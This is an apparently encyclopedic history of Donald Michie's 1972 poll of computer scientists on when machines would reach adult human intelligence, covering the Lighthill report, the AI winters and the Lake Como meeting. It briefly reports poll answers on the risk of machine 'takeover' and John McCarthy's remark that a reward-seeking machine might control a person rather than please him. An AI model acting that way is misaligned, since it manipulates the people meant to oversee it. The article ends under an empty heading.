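# Polls of Computer Scientists on Machine Intelligence, 1972 to 2006

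## What were the two polls, and what was happening in AI when they were taken?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people need intelligence for, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or finding the way across a cluttered room. AI researchers have disagreed from the start about how long it would take to build a machine with the general intelligence of an adult. They have mostly given their opinions individually, in lectures and interviews, but occasionally someone has polled a group. Two of these polls date from 1972 and 2006.

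Donald Michie published the earlier poll in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. He led the Department of Machine Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh; he and many others in Britain called AI "machine intelligence". Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, working in the field or close to it, estimated among other things how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" (adult human level, for short). Michie dates the poll only to "last year", which probably means 1972, given the publication date. But the article grew out of lectures he gave in November 1972, and if the phrase comes from those lectures, the poll took place in 1971.

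The later poll took place at AI@50, a conference that Dartmouth College in New Hampshire held on 13–15 July 2006. The conference marked fifty years since the summer workshop that gave the field its name. The audience used handheld keypads to vote on a similar multiple-choice question and could see the totals at once.

### The workshop of 1956

John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth, planned the original workshop with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for the higher functions of the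 brain, but they thought the greater difficulty was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers.

Respondents who accept the conjecture can treat reaching adult human level as a job of unknown length and estimate how many years it will take, but those who reject it have no estimate to give. If the only question is "how many years?", they must either give a very large number or not answer.

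The workshop opened on 18 June 1956 and lasted about eight weeks, and the organisers invited 47 people, according to the University of Sydney (2024). McCarthy was disappointed by the lack of collaboration, recalling at AI@50 that the participants came at different times and mostly kept to their own research. They did not agree on a common theory or method. The workshop's lasting results were the name "artificial intelligence", usually credited to McCarthy, and a shared conviction that computers could do intelligent things. In Britain, Michie's article and the official survey of the field that appeared soon after it both date the subject from a paper that Alan Turing wrote in 1947, not from the workshop.

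### Edinburgh and the Lighthill report

Michie had been at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, at the same time as Turing. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, uses the Royal Society's archives to describe what followed. In 1966 Michie became director of Edinburgh's new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, set up with the help of a large grant from the Science Research Council, the main source of public money for university science. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had turned to the study of memory, joined him in 1967. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, the others quarrelled over who should do the administration and who should have the computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. Even so, Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, counts nearly eighty papers, books and theses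 from his own department between 1968 and 1973, and its robot FREDDY had a reputation abroad.

Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer, and the Council wanted to know whether the field was worth the money. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, supplied an opinion. Accounts differ on who asked him. Lighthill writes that the Council's chairman decided to commission an independent report from an outsider. Michie insists that the chairman, Sir Brian Flowers, made the request on a personal basis and that the Council as a body had no part in it. Michie adds that the Council had its own review at the time, dated June 1972, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. McCarthy, who reviewed Lighthill's report, also names Flowers as the person who requested it.

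It is less clear how independent the report was. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers, where the correspondence with Flowers begins in September 1971, and found that the Council gave a "preliminary steer" to the report's direction. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, makes the stronger claim that Lighthill was commissioned specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Agar's milder wording seems safer to rely on, since the Council could steer what the report looked into without deciding its conclusions.

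Lighthill spent about two months reading the literature and exchanging letters and talking with people in the field. He then divided AI into three parts. A was advanced automation, such as machines that read characters or assemble products. C was computer-based studies of the central nervous system. B was a "bridge" activity between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. He used "robot" to mean any device that mimics human functions without doing a useful job, including a chess program. Michie's kind of work fell largely under B.

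Lighthill found respectable if modest progress in A and C. He found little in B, which made him doubt that AI was a single field. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows with the size of a problem until no computer can handle them. If a game offers thirty moves at every turn, looking two turns ahead means considering 900 lines of play, and looking six turns ahead means considering 729 million. He argued that programs coped only where people had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. After twenty-five years, the best chess programs played like good amateurs in an English county club, and he thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

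Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex whose reply the Council printed with the report, objected that B should stand for basic research, with aims of its own. McCarthy (1973) made much the same point in a draft review, arguing that Lighthill had defined the field in a way that left out what most of its members were trying to do, which was to study intelligent behaviour for its own sake. This criticism of the classification seems right, but it does not answer Lighthill's finding that the programs had achieved less than their makers had promised. His evidence for that finding bears on Michie's poll.

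The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) describes what AI researchers believed in 1972. Lighthill writes that most workers in the field admitted to pronounced disappointment, and that those studying general problem-solving programs had mostly given up expecting such systems in the twentieth century. He also quotes letters from scientists he calls able and respected, one of whom thought an all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s, while another wrote of machines exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000. Some researchers, he adds, had recovered their optimism after Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill lists fifty-one people whose work or advice he used, but he does not count their opinions as Michie did,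 and both men were arguing a case.

Lighthill's report and the poll overlapped. The report is dated July 1972 and circulated privately among government departments before it was published. Michie knew of it by August 1972, the date of a paper of his that Agar cites, titled "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'". His *Nature* article of February 1973 lists the report as its first reference, still "to be published", and cites it only for the date of the field's birth. His next sentence declares that the new subject is here to stay, which may be an answer to Lighthill, though he does not say so. In the same month the FREDDY project lost its funding. The Council published the report in April, and in June Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC filmed. Michie's article does not show whether the people who answered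 the poll had seen the report, but most probably had not, since it circulated only among officials in 1972.

According to Bushell, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the *Lighthill Report* was published. An overview accompanying the report's online text describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Michie remembered that trained researchers had no choice but to take posts overseas. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with Michie on the sidelines. Both men were defending their own conduct, but the next large British programme in the area came only after a review meeting in September 1982, which fits Michie's account better than Lighthill's.

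### Two winters and the boom between them

The British cuts belong to what many histories call the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest which they date from the mid-1970s to about 1980. They place a second winter between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. The name came into use after the first winter. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated hopes might end in a collapse that some people already called the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. The people who answered Michie's questions in 1972 did not know the term or the idea that the field moved in cycles.

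The first AI winter may not have happened outside a few places. Communications of the ACM cites the membership of SIGART, the society's AI group, which almost tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Those figures measure how many people took an interest, and they come from a mainly American body. They don't cover British grants or the few American laboratories that depended on military money, which Congress had tied more closely to military needs in 1973. A field can gain members while its best-known centres are short of money. The dispute hardly matters for dating the polls, because by all accounts the Edinburgh cuts began in 1973, after the first poll.

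A boom followed, centred on expert systems, programs that hold hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with a human specialist. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known case, a system called XCON that the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into workable machines. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a large computing programme, the Fifth Generation Project, and fear of it led governments in America and Europe to increase funding. Companies that had bought expert systems then found that they needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave up its flagship attempt at a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987, and the start-up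 companies lost their customers.

By the usual dating of the AI winters, the *Nature* poll was taken before the first and the AI@50 poll after the second. Neither was taken during the expert-systems boom between them, when one would expect the most confident answers, so the two results alone cannot show whether opinion rose and fell with funding.

The phrase "after the second winter" needs qualifying, however. The column on the bust describes a two-decade slump, which would include July 2006. Part of its evidence is a count of words in printed books, where mentions of artificial intelligence in 2010 were less than a third as common as at their peak and still falling. Another column, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Both series are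 hard to reconcile with the winter's usual end date in the mid-1990s. Perhaps AI@50 met during a slow recovery that few people outside the field had noticed.

Since Michie's poll, programs that learned probabilities from large collections of examples had displaced many that reasoned by hand-written rules. One team had used statistical methods to translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though none of its members spoke Arabic, and a driverless car had won a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. Neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI, remained marginal. Ambitions had also narrowed. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence and that researchers had retreated into special subproblems. The speakers at AI@50 disagreed about logic and probability,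 and about whether machines should imitate human psychology. Five people who had attended the 1956 meeting were there, including McCarthy and Minsky.

### Medians, open-ended answers and selection effects

People who report forecasts prefer the median to the ordinary average because one extreme guess has little effect on it. The median is the middle answer, with as many answers above it as below it. Suppose nine engineers predict how many years it will take for a bridge to open, and they answer 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100. The median is 20 years and the average is 32. If the last engineer had said 1,000 instead of 100, the average would rise to 132 but the median would still be 20.

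Now suppose the engineers tick boxes instead of writing numbers, and the last box is "more than 50 years". This is an open-ended category, meaning it has no upper limit. The engineers who said 60 and 100 tick it, and nobody can calculate the average because the box gives no figure for them. The median is still known if fewer than half of the nine engineers tick that box. If five tick it, the median is somewhere above 50 years, and might be 51 or 500. An engineer who thinks the bridge will never open may have to tick the same box, unless the form has a separate "never" box. When the median falls in the last box, any exact figure quoted for it includes a guess about what the people who ticked that box meant.

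A selection effect is a different problem, and no arithmetic on the answers can correct it. Suppose the nine engineers all work for the company that hopes to build the bridge. Colleagues who thought the project hopeless took other jobs years ago, so nobody asked them, and the median of 20 years reflects only the views of the hopeful ones who stayed. A larger sample from the same company would have the same fault. People who work on machine intelligence, or who travel to a conference on it, may likewise differ from computer scientists in general. The AI winters could also have caused some selection, since later polls would have missed researchers who left the field or the country when the money stopped.

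## What did Michie's poll ask, and what were the answers?

Michie covers the poll briefly, starting near the foot of the fifth page of a six-page article that is mostly about programs that play games, plan a robot's movements or interpret drawings. Under the heading "Implications and Forecasting", he writes that an objective way to predict how fast machine intelligence will develop, and how it will affect society, would be desirable, but "an objective basis is lacking at present". Until someone finds one, he writes, it is only possible to record "samples of subjective opinion", of which the poll is one, and to sort out what better studies might look into.

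In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a history of AI researchers' views on social responsibility in the 1970s, Powell (2023) interprets the publication of the results as reflecting a desire to apply objective methods of prediction to social questions. Michie did hope for such methods, but he did not present an opinion poll as one.

### What Michie himself thought was near

Just before the poll, Michie makes a forecast of his own, and it concerns a much humbler machine. Two years earlier he had discussed in *Nature* an "integrated cognitive system", a single program that combined the main abilities of an intelligent agent. He had suggested that a "working model" on a laboratory scale would indicate whether the full system was feasible. In 1973 he lists what a working model must be able to do:

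- form an internal representation of its surroundings, with the features that matter for its task;
- use the representation to make plans;
- check its surroundings while it acts, and switch to another branch of the plan if it has to;
- recover when a plan fails;
- cope with complex and untidy surroundings;
- take on new goals and find its own way of reaching them;
- revise the representation in the light of past failures and successes.

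The program that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back scores well only on checking its surroundings and switching branches. A spacecraft's world is so simple and predictable that a few equations describe it, and the programmers could write a routine for every probable situation. Michie thinks a trip down to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs may be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet. A vehicle that explored Mars on its own would need all seven abilities, and he reports that a ten-year programme of research would have to come first.

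Each ability already existed in some experimental system, and some systems had most of them. The weak point was inductive generalisation, or learning general rules from particular cases, which Michie considers central to intelligence and the least understood of the seven. Even so, he writes that complete working models, "at the most primitive level, now seem not very far off". He calls the time needed to upgrade them to "near-human intellectual performance" "a topic for separate consideration", and discusses the poll immediately afterwards.

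Michie's optimism in the article is about a crude working model, while the dates in the poll are for a machine with an adult human's intelligence. He gives no year for the working model and no estimate of his own for adult human level. A respondent could have agreed with him that a crude working model was close and still have answered "more than 50 years" to the question about an adult's intelligence.

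Michie also gives good reasons to expect a long delay between the two. He points out that everyone is a "Grandmaster" at finding the way across a room or putting parts together by hand after a lifetime of practice, so people think these tasks are simple until they try to program them. Language has a similar difficulty, which he illustrates with an example from Winograd. Councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" fear violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocate revolution. A reader knows at once that "they" are the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second, but only because the reader knows something about politics. Michie concludes that a program able to interpret any text would need as much knowledge as the people who write the texts.

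### Four questions about years

The figure at the end of the article has four curves, one for each of the following events. The respondents estimated the number of years before:

- a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level";
- "significant industrial spin-off";
- contributions from machine intelligence to brain studies;
- contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence.

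The two questions about the brain fit the aim Michie states on his first page, which is a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He compares the field with aerodynamics, which most people associate with aeroplanes although it also applies to birds. If the theory covers both machines and brains, discoveries about one should help with the other, and the poll had a separate question for each direction.

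The respondents had some evidence about industrial uses. A robot at Stanford University could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, entirely by touch. Michie reports that industrial laboratories in America and Japan were also taking up automatic assembly. As far as the article shows, nobody told the respondents how much of this would count as a "significant" spin-off.

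The respondents may not have read the phrase about adult human level. Powell found Michie's questionnaire in the Rockefeller Foundation's archive, among the papers of a small conference that Michie organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. The questionnaire asked about machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", which is a slightly easier target than intelligence "at" that level. According to Powell, the 67 computer scientists received the same survey. If so, Michie probably tightened the wording when he wrote the caption, and the published results are answers to the looser question. Otherwise, he may have revised the form before sending it out again. The difference would matter most for respondents who expected machines to come close to human ability long before they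 equalled it.

Neither version of the wording defines adult intelligence. By 1973 the program Heuristic DENDRAL could identify certain kinds of organic compound better than chemists with doctorates, and an older program played draughts as well as a good county player, so each had already passed most adults on a narrow task. Respondents could have pictured a machine that held a sensible conversation, one that did a skilled job, or one that did everything an adult can do, which is presumably the furthest away. Michie had shown in his list of seven abilities that he could define a milestone precisely enough for people to check, but he did not do the same for adult human level.

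Powell describes the answer scale as running from five to fifty years, but the published counts include another option, "more than 50 years". She may have mentioned only the numbered points, or Michie may have added the last option for the larger group.

### The counts for adult human level

*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number of people who chose each answer. Stuart wrote the post on behalf of Kaj Sotala, who had worked on an analysis of past AI predictions. The table adds percentages, running totals and the calendar year each answer implies if the poll took place in 1972.

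| Years until adult human level | Respondents | Share of the 63 answers | Running total | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | 17 | 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 32% | 37 | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | 63 | After 2022 |

The answers add up to 63, although Michie writes that 67 people took part. Most likely, four people skipped the question. Michie reports another result as "of those replying", so at least one question had gaps. Someone who thought the milestone impossible, or too vague to date, would have had a reason to skip this one. It is also possible that someone miscopied the numbers, or that Michie's 67 includes forms he could not use.

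Michie's results can probably be checked against a second printed version. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, a table on page 116 of Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, appears to contain the same data. Their own study was a Delphi study, a survey of experts in repeated rounds, and it asked about dates for future AI products. Later readers have confused the two. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that a collection of AI predictions by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed Michie's poll a second time under the names of Firschein and Coles, who mention it in their paper.

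Grace also gives 63 respondents and a median of fifty years, which agrees with the counts in the table above. This is weak support, because she and Stuart may both have relied on the same transcription. Michie's text gives no count for any of the answers, so the original article cannot settle the matter on its own. He also does not discuss the results for industry or brain studies in the text. Of the four questions in the figure, Grace, Stuart and AI Impacts discuss only the one about adult human level. Numbers for the other three have to be read off Michie's curves or taken from the table in Firschein and colleagues.

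The most common answer was "more than 50 years", but a majority, 37 of the 63, chose 50 years or less. AI Impacts describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, which is fair, though the last group had ten more people than the first. It also says that almost all of them expected adult human level to be more than twenty years away. That is too strong, because only 46 of the 63, or 73 per cent, gave a time longer than 20 years. Sixteen answered "20 years" and one gave a shorter time, so it would be accurate to say that almost all expected it to take at least twenty years.

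### Why the median is "50 years"

The median answer was "50 years". There were 63 answers, so the median is the 32nd when they are ordered from shortest to longest. Nobody answered "5 years", one person answered "10 years" and sixteen answered "20 years", for a total of 17. The next twenty people, the 18th to the 37th, answered "50 years".

The four missing people could not have changed the middle answer, "50 years". With all 67 answers, the middle one would have been the 34th. If all four had said "20 years" or less, the running total would be 21 at "20 years" and 41 at "50 years". If all four had said "more than 50 years", the totals would be 17 and 37. In both cases, the 34th answer would be "50 years".

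A small shift among those who did answer would have had more effect. If six of the twenty who chose "50 years" had chosen "more than 50 years" instead, that group would have had 32 of the 63 answers. The median would then have been in an open-ended category, so it would have had no exact value. Fifteen people would have had to move from "50 years" to "20 years" to bring the median down.

For the same reason, the ordinary average can't be calculated. Taking the other answers at face value, it would be about 62 years if all 26 people in the last group meant 100 years, and about 104 if they meant 200. The middle half of the answers has no exact upper limit either. Ranked from shortest to longest, it runs from 20 years (the 16th answer) to "more than 50 years" (the 48th).

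### Why a more exact year is misleading

The usual way to get a finer estimate of the median than 50 years is to interpolate, which here means assuming that the twenty people who answered "50 years" really held opinions spread evenly between 20 and 50. Half of 63 is 31.5, and seventeen people gave shorter times, so the midpoint lies 14.5 people into the group of twenty, or 72.5 per cent of the way through it. That gives 20 + 0.725 × 30 = 41.75, or about 42 years. Counting from 1972, that is 2014.

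The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on how respondents chose between the options. Interpolating from 20 assumes that they read the options as upper limits, so that someone who expected the milestone in 25 years chose "50 years" because 20 was too short. Someone else with the same opinion might have chosen "20 years" because it was closer. Sotala used the closest option when he sorted dated predictions from other sources into Michie's options, counting anything from 15 up to 35 years as "20 years" and anything from 35 up to 50 as "50 years". Grace likewise suggests that respondents who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. If the range for the group of twenty begins at 35 rather than 20, the same interpolation gives about 46 years, or 2018.

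The assumption that opinions were evenly spread may be wrong. The options were unequally spaced, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, and people who estimate long delays may think in proportions, so that the step from 20 to 25 years seems as large as the step from 40 to 50. Spreading the twenty people evenly on a proportional scale between 20 and 50 years gives about 39 years, or 2011. Taking the answers literally gives 50 years, or 2022, the year Grace uses.

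The same 63 answers therefore give a median forecast of 2011, 2014, 2018 or 2022, depending on the assumption used, and nothing in the answers favours one assumption over another. The counts support only the statement that the median answer was 50 years. A later writer who quotes 2014 as the median forecast is also assuming something about how respondents filled in the form.

The starting year is a smaller uncertainty. Michie's "last year" could mean 1971, which would move every date in the table back a year. Powell describes the poll of the 67 as a later use of the questionnaire from Lake Como, which would put it after June 1972. But her source for the poll is Michie's article, so she may have inferred the order of events.

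### Culture and "takeover"

Two further questions do not appear in the figure because their answers were not numbers of years. One concerned the effect on people's intellectual and cultural life if machine intelligence achieved its goals. Michie reports that most respondents expected it to be "enhanced rather than to atrophy". The questionnaire that Powell describes had a third option, that human culture would be "unaffected", which Michie does not mention. Without the counts, we cannot tell whether "most" means most of everyone who answered or most of those who expected a change.

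Michie does not record what kind of improvement the respondents expected. On the last page of the article, he summarises the ideas of the working party at Lake Como. Automated factories might bring back the variety of goods that craftsmen once made. Computers might help artists, composers and mathematicians, and hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writing. These hopes came from ten people at a conference, so they illustrate the question but do not explain the larger group's answers.

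The other question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie gives no figures and does not say how many people left the question blank. If all 67 replied, about 33 chose "negligible" and perhaps 30 chose "substantial". AI Impacts describes the respondents as roughly divided between these two answers, which is a reasonable summary if the form offered only the three that Michie names.

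The three words are far apart in meaning. Someone who saw a one in fifty chance of a takeover might not call that negligible, because the outcome would be so serious, but might hesitate to call it substantial. With no answer in between, two people with the same opinion could have given different answers. "Ultimate" also removes any time limit, so people who expected machines to reach adult human level only after 2022 could still see a substantial risk. Michie does not compare the answers to the two questions, though it would be useful to know whether the 17 people who expected such a machine within 20 years were more worried than the rest.

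The respondents may not have agreed on what a takeover was, either. One of the papers that Michie chose for Lake Como was by Jack Good, a friend from Bletchley Park, who had written in 1966 of a "possibility that the human race will become redundant". Michie's own example in *Nature* is less dramatic. He describes computer networks that run a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and that gradually acquire the ability to plan and make decisions. He worries that the inhabitants will come to depend on systems that nobody fully understands or controls. He suggests auditing computer programs, writing programs that can analyse other programs, and teaching people how to use intelligent systems. A respondent thinking of this kind of dependence could have called the risk substantial without believing that machines would ever try to seize power.

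## Who answered Michie's poll, and why was it taken?

Michie describes the people who answered his poll only as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He does not name them or their institutions, or say how many came from each country. Nor does he say who chose them or how, how many people received the questions but did not answer, or whether the respondents signed their forms.

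"Close to" is the vaguest part of the description. The phrase might have covered a programming language designer, who might have been competing with the field for grants and computer time. Michie's totals combine such people with those who worked in the field, so we can't tell from them whether people with less at stake gave longer forecasts.

The missing response rate is a more serious gap. Of the 63 answers about adult human level, 37 were 50 years or less and 26 were more than 50. If another twelve people received the form but threw it away because they thought the idea hopeless, counting them with the 26 would give 38 out of 75 and move the median above 50 years. Michie could easily have lost twelve replies if he sent the form by post. Lowering the median to 20 years would take thirty missing people who all expected the milestone within 20 years.

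The best clue to whom Michie would have polled is the guest list for the conference he organised at Lake Como in June 1972. Powell found that he spoke of wanting varied viewpoints but mostly invited friends and fellow researchers from a few well-connected universities and companies. She calls this network the "AI establishment", a term from James Fleck's work on the field. If Michie chose the poll's respondents in the same way, the 67 were largely people he already knew. He could also have reached Americans in person, since he was receiving letters at Syracuse University in New York State in April 1972. But this is a guess from his habits, and choosing people for a poll is different from choosing guests for a ten-person conference.

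### Who wrote the questions, and when?

Michie refers to a poll "taken last year" without saying who took it, and AI Impacts considers it unclear whether he ran it himself. Powell found a questionnaire among the Lake Como papers at the Rockefeller Archive Center in New York. She lists it under Michie's name and dates it 1972. It shares unusual wording with the published poll: "industrial spin-off", culture that might "atrophy" or be "enhanced", and an ultimate "take-over". Two people would hardly have chosen all of these phrases independently, so Michie almost certainly wrote the questions. This doesn't prove that he distributed them to the 67 or counted the replies.

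Powell does not mention the two questions about brain studies in her description of the Lake Como form. Either she left them out or Michie added them for the larger group. She consulted Michie's papers at the British Library, but does not report finding completed forms from the 67 or a list of their names.

The poll's date is less certain than its authorship, because "last year" means 1971 rather than 1972 if Michie kept the phrase unchanged from his lectures. Two other phrases in the article fit a text written in 1972, which suggests that he did not update everything. He counts twenty-five years from Turing's 1947 paper, and he places his own 1970 *Nature* article "two years ago". Either figure could, however, have been rounded in early 1973.

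Michie also mentions a paper that his Edinburgh group is to present "next month" at a conference on industrial robots in Nottingham. The date of that conference could settle which year he meant by "last year." If it met in March 1973, he revised the text for the February issue, and "last year" most likely means 1972. If it met in December 1972, he was still using the wording of his lectures, and 1971 is a real possibility.

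The poll more likely dates from 1972, because that is what "last year" would normally mean in a February 1973 magazine, and Powell also dates the questionnaire to 1972. But a 1971 poll would also fit the history of the Lake Como conference, which Michie had been discussing with the Rockefeller Foundation since August 1970. He could have polled the 67 while preparing for the conference, then taken the same form to Italy. Powell puts the conference before the poll, but in the article she relies on, Michie mentions the two a few paragraphs apart without connecting them or saying which came first.

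Michie does not tie the poll to the meeting, and AI Impacts does not mention the meeting. Powell connects the two, and the shared wording supports a link between the questions. None of them says whether the people at Lake Como were among the 67. At most eight of the ten could have been, since one was a Scottish banker and another worked for a Japanese company. Michie presumably gave them copies of the form for both the first day and the last to see whether the discussion would change their minds. Powell doesn't report their answers from either day.

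### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The meeting took place on 11–15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como. McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, was there as a "lay assessor", and Michie was the tenth. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he was writing on the letterhead of Stanford's computer science department that April.)

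Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist at Strathclyde University, also attended. Michie insisted to the Foundation that she was a full member. William Olson, the director of the villa, gave way but grouped her with the other participants' wives, and Green left her out of his written outline of the discussions. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

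Michie's plans changed as the meeting approached. In April 1971 he wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and he described its subject to the Foundation entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's intellectual image of themselves, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title referred to the "social implications" of the research, and the group was to consider good applications as well as bad ones.

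The poll has questions that suit both versions of the plan. Those about culture and takeover correspond to the threats that Michie listed in 1971, so he may have wanted to know whether his colleagues shared his worries. The question about industrial spin-off and the two about brain studies concern benefits. These three cover the parts of AI that Lighthill treated most kindly in his report, automation and the study of the nervous system. In February 1972 Michie complained in a letter that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and an expert forecast of useful results in those areas would have helped him. No document shows that he wrote the questions for that purpose, though, and his interest in a theory covering both machines and brains would explain the two about brain studies without reference to Lighthill.

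Michie's article suggests a simpler motive, describing the outline of topics from Lake Como and the collection of relevant documents as an early stage of a study that would take a number of years. After the meeting he asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it, consulting the same group and some outside experts. The poll looks like a first attempt to gather the sort of evidence such a study would need. Balfour warned him that the others had shown little support for continuing. Michie tried to reconvene the group at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976 but failed each time for lack of money and participants, and Powell mentions no second poll.

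### What the group feared and hoped for

Green's outline lists more specific fears than the poll's single word "takeover". People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they could not understand complicated systems. Networks running a city might disregard human values. Machine intelligence could help "political megalomaniacs", or make possible a democratic tyranny in which the majority used better techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion. The group also feared cut-throat competition between countries to develop it.

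The hopes in the outline are larger and vaguer, and include an enlarged mental life for ordinary citizens, computer-based coaching in cultural awareness, and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to the scientific understanding of the universe. The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers in "mixed societies".

Some of the proposed remedies were political, such as having governments monitor and control access to large databases and identify the critical links in society where monitoring would do the most good. Most were technical, such as research on programs that could understand other programs. Green also suggested that computers might help to check new policies. The outline contains no proposal to limit the research itself.

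A respondent who answered "substantial" to the question about takeover could have had any of these dangers in mind, except perhaps the competition between countries. Only a few of these dangers require a machine with an adult's intelligence. A government could use databases and much simpler programs to persecute its opponents, for example. This may help explain how the group could take the risk seriously even though most of its members expected machines to be decades away from adult human level.

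### McCarthy's forecast: five years or five hundred

Before the meeting, McCarthy told Michie in a letter dated 21 April 1972 that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody knew how long it would take. The time required "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". He thought the field still needed some fundamental discoveries, had most likely not yet identified the fundamental problems, and might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

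McCarthy's forecast ran from the shortest option on Michie's scale, five years, to far into the open-ended category, so ticking any one box would have suggested much more confidence than he had. The form had no place for an answer such as "it depends on a discovery", so anyone among the 67 who thought as McCarthy did would have had to choose a number or leave the question blank. A cluster of answers at 50 years could therefore include people who expected the milestone in about 2022 and others who picked a middling number because they had no idea when it would come.

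McCarthy also thought machines would quickly pass adult human level, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. He therefore thought it unlikely that robots and people would ever live as equal partners. He also doubted that machines would want freedom or power, since programmers would have to go to some trouble to give them human motives.

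McCarthy was less relaxed about systems that improved themselves in ways their makers did not understand. If a machine were designed to get a person to press a reward button, it might be easier for the machine to control the person than to please him. McCarthy judged existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous. He wanted researchers to understand intelligence before programming it, and he thought policy on human-level machines could wait until they knew more. He thought an intelligent system could even help set that policy by predicting the results of different choices. He ended by doubting that the conference would be useful and warned that participants might "just waste each other's time".

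### Was it really too early?

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in claiming that 1972 was "too early" to consider the effects of their research. They compiled a detailed list of dangers, yet the conclusion they all signed asked for more time for machine intelligence to develop and did not commit them to any further work. She attributes this to fear of losing money and confidence that their own research would eventually produce the answers.

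Powell's evidence about money applies mainly to Michie. By the time he set the final agenda, he knew that Lighthill's assessment threatened his department, and the benefits entered the programme as that threat grew. The evidence is the timing, which Powell presents as an indication that Lighthill might have influenced Michie. As she recognises, the charge of delay also fits Michie least well of the participants, because he spent the next few years trying to get people to continue the discussion.

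The case against McCarthy is weaker in one respect. Powell quotes him as saying that it was "too early to speculate", but she takes the phrase from a passage in Margaret Boden's 2016 book that she corrects elsewhere, because it claims that McCarthy refused to attend. In his letter McCarthy speculates freely about human motivation and even about occupying the galaxy, and asks only for policy to wait. That position is consistent with his range of five to five hundred years, since rules for a machine that nobody knew how to build might have been useless when it arrived. But the letter does support Powell's point about his faith in the research. If the machine could come in five years, waiting for its advice on its own regulation was a considerable gamble.

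Powell's objection is strongest for dangers that did not depend on human-level intelligence. Michie himself writes that the backbone of the networks that would control cities "will develop anyway" from ordinary computing. A forecast that adult human-level intelligence was far off was therefore no reason to put off thinking about such dangers.

### How the respondents' stake could have affected their answers

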